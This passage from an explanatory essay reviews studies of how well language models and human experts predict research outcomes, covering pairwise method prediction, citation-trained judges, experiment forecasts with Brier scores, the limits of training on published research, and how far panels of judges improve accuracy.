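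Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points.

A reader of the *TASTE* post objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort might improve both sides' judgments, but the labels would still be opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts could have been right. About 23% of the researchers' disagreements came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalize, and only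 experiments could settle those.

### Ratings before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out. The ideas were for improving how people prompt language models, and experts had already rated them. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished papers and code.

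The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after the work, and the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the early scores predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

| Score | AI ideas | Correlation | Human ideas | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 |
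| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 |

Expert ratings of an idea barely predicted its score after someone had tried it. With only 19 or 24 ideas in each group, a true correlation of 0.3 could still produce figures like these, so the study can't show that early ratings are worthless, though it does make a strong relationship unlikely.

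In the early ratings, reviewers also expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones, but after the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure. That final difference could be due to chance when each idea is treated as one data point. The larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is much harder to explain by chance. The AI ideas looked better than they were even though nobody had trained the agent to please these reviewers.

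The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the work was done, many assumed that the method would succeed and judged how interesting its success would be. Afterward, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea had impressed a reviewer because it included tests with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer called this a weakness. Researchers replaced the human evaluation in six AI ideas this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the main results.

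### Predicting which method wins

Judges have done better on a narrower question with a definite answer. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which one had scored better on most of the benchmarks. A language model summarized each method without giving its results. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. They tested it on 1,585 newer pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the same method when the order was swapped.

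| Judge | Pairs | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 with search, before training | 1,585 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 with search, after training | 1,585 | 77% |
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 on the same pairs | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 on unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The rise from 52% to 77% is the strongest evidence that early judgment can improve, because it rests on so many pairs. Other leading models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, also did no better than chance without this training. They apparently lacked practice at the task, since the search tool gave them the same papers.

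The comparison with people is less certain. The trained model got seven more of the 45 pairs right than the experts' majority did, which could be luck. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The 60% for the best experts overstates their ability, because Wen and colleagues picked them after seeing who had done best.

The 33 unpublished pairs came from the projects Si and colleagues had run, so the model couldn't have read the results. It got 21 right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair also compared a new idea with an existing method, so a judge could do better than chance just by knowing how often new ideas win.

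Wen and colleagues checked whether the trained model relied on superficial features, such as mathematical complexity. They tested 289 such features, which a language model had proposed. On average, the trained model was right 81.3% of the time when the feature was more prominent in the winning method and 68.5% of the time when it wasn't. It probably used some shortcuts, or features that correlated with real quality, but these can't account for most of its accuracy.

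*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reached a similar result using outcomes from public leaderboards. Small trained models predicted the winner at least as well as leading models. Like Wen and colleagues, the paper suggests using such a judge to reward agents for their ideas, but it doesn't yet show that this would help an agent choose better ones.

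### Judges trained on citations

A benchmark score shows whether a method worked in one set of experiments, but not whether other researchers later found it useful. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as a sign of this later influence. They drew on 2.1 million papers published through 2024 to build 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair having far more citations than the other. They then used GRPO to train a model to predict which paper had more citations from the two titles and abstracts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

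The table gives the accuracy of their model with 30 billion weights.

| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a leading AI conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

As in the study of competing methods, an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders. This rule makes some gains look larger than they are. An untrained model with 1.5 billion weights scored only 5.3%, far below a coin toss, evidently because its answer usually depended on which paper came first. Small models therefore improved partly by learning to choose the same paper in either order.

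The 30-billion-parameter model's gains look more like real judgment. They persisted on papers published after the original model's release, and on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist or covering closely matched topics. The model had therefore learned more than which famous researchers and fashionable fields attract citations.

But citations measure attention, so a surprising false result can collect many of them, including from papers that refute it, while a careful negative result may get few. The judge was also good at predicting online attention, which suggests it learned what makes research appealing to readers. The papers from 2025 had little time to collect citations, so that test measures quick success more than lasting influence. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first, and suggest modeling how citations grow over time.

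### Forecasts of new experiments

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had agents attempt every proposed experiment instead of relying on published results. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, usually in batches of five. Before a batch ran, the agent that proposed it set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked the experiments. Other agents then attempted all of them, including those ranked last, and three models audited the results.

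Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers had passed. So they could predict something. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments.

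Their rankings were less useful. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first. Models acting as outside judges also favored obvious experiments, and their top choices were less likely than random picks to go beyond the paper in an unexpected way. Using such rankings as a reward could teach an agent to propose safe work.

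The experiments ran for at most 45 minutes each, and the auditors were models, so the study provides little evidence about whether a larger finding would hold up. *IdeaTaste* (2026) looked further ahead by having six models write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature available in 2025, then comparing them with papers from 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approach. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the real papers on expected success. Again, the approaches researchers chose to publish weren't necessarily the right ones.

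Models do much better when they can correct their guesses. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model chose one experiment at a time, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to choose the next. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Across seven of the eight research tasks, the best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

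This is good evidence that leading models can choose experiments well, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But they designed the tasks to give quick feedback, so a model that starts with a poor idea can drop it after an hour. In a project with one three-month experiment, the model would have to recognize the poor idea before running anything, which is the skill Kanke found to be weak.

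### Past research as a source of verdicts

The judges trained on benchmark results and citations avoid the wait in the same way, by using old projects whose outcomes are already known. A researcher gives the judge only the information available at the start of each project and compares its prediction with what happened. Running two new three-month projects for each of the 6,000 training pairs, 80 projects at a time, would take a laboratory 37.5 years.

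Past research could also supply the hundreds of finished projects needed to check whether a critic's probabilities are accurate. This makes it the most practical source of data for training a critic to judge slow research, but it has several weaknesses.

The model's training data may already contain the answers. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues tested on methods published after the training data ended, and kept later papers out of the model's searches. This is harder when outcomes take longer to arrive. Testing predictions about the next two years requires a model whose training data ended at least two years ago, so the newest models can't be tested this way. Older models can also perform worse. GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, reached only 53.7% after training on the same 6,000 pairs, perhaps partly because its original training data included too little recent research.

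Unpublished results avoid this problem. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test that uses 21 private results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. The design is clean, but 21 results are too few to measure modest skill, because someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time.

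Knowledge of the outcome can also leak through the description of a project. Authors write a paper after they have seen the results, and by then they may have fixed the method's worst problems, so a summary of the paper may describe a better plan than the one they started with. Wen and colleagues told the summarizing model to leave out results, and they took descriptions of older methods from the original papers to reduce bias. Neither step can recover the original plan, but laboratories could preserve their own plans by saving each proposal before work begins.

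The most serious weakness of training a judge on published research is probably that many failures go unpublished. Suppose 25 of 100 ideas work, and researchers publish 20 of those but only 5 of the 75 that fail. Then 80% of the published ideas work, so a judge trained on them would greatly overestimate a new idea's chances. Having the judge compare two ideas avoids this mistake. But pairs in which both ideas would have failed may never appear in the literature, and an agent that is still learning may produce many such pairs.

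The execution studies by Si and colleagues and Kanke are valuable because they include ideas that didn't work. But such studies take a lot of time when people do the work, and the 43 projects took about 4,400 hours. A laboratory could build a similar record with much less extra work by keeping records of the failures from research it was going to do anyway.

### What a judge's accuracy is worth

Even a judge that is right 60% of the time can be useful for choosing projects. Suppose a laboratory picks one project from each of 80 pairs, and exactly one project in each pair will succeed. On average, picking at random gives 40 successes, a judge with 60% accuracy gives 48, and one with 77% accuracy gives about 62.

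The difference is larger in training. Suppose one way of working is always better than another, and a judge whose mistakes are random compares projects done each way. At 60% accuracy, it takes about 96 comparisons before the judge's average preference for the better way is twice its standard error, compared with about 10 at 77%.

Using several judges seems like an easy way to improve accuracy. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, the chance that at least three are right is

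10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

A majority vote of the five judges is therefore right about 68% of the time. But if all five follow the same misleading cue, such as a confident writing style, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is still right only 60% of the time. The table also includes a case in between, where the judges all give the same answer on half the pairs and make independent errors on the rest.

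| Number of judges | Independent errors | Same answer on half the pairs | Same answer on every pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 72% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% | 60% |

Real judges seem to share errors. In the study by Wen and colleagues, experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, whereas five independent judges with 60% accuracy would agree with theirs about 70% of the time. Yet the experts' majority picked the better method in only 48.9% of pairs.

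Kanke found that averaging six models' forecasts improved accuracy only slightly. The models' Brier scores averaged about 0.193, and their average forecast scored 0.179, no better than the best single model. This reduction equals the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average, which implies that the models typically differed from that average by only about 12 percentage points. Models from the same company ranked experiments more similarly than models from different companies did.

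Before relying on a panel, a laboratory can check for shared errors by having the judges assess past projects that none of them know about. If five judges with 60% accuracy make independent errors, all of them will be wrong on about 1% of pairs, compared with 40% if they always agree.
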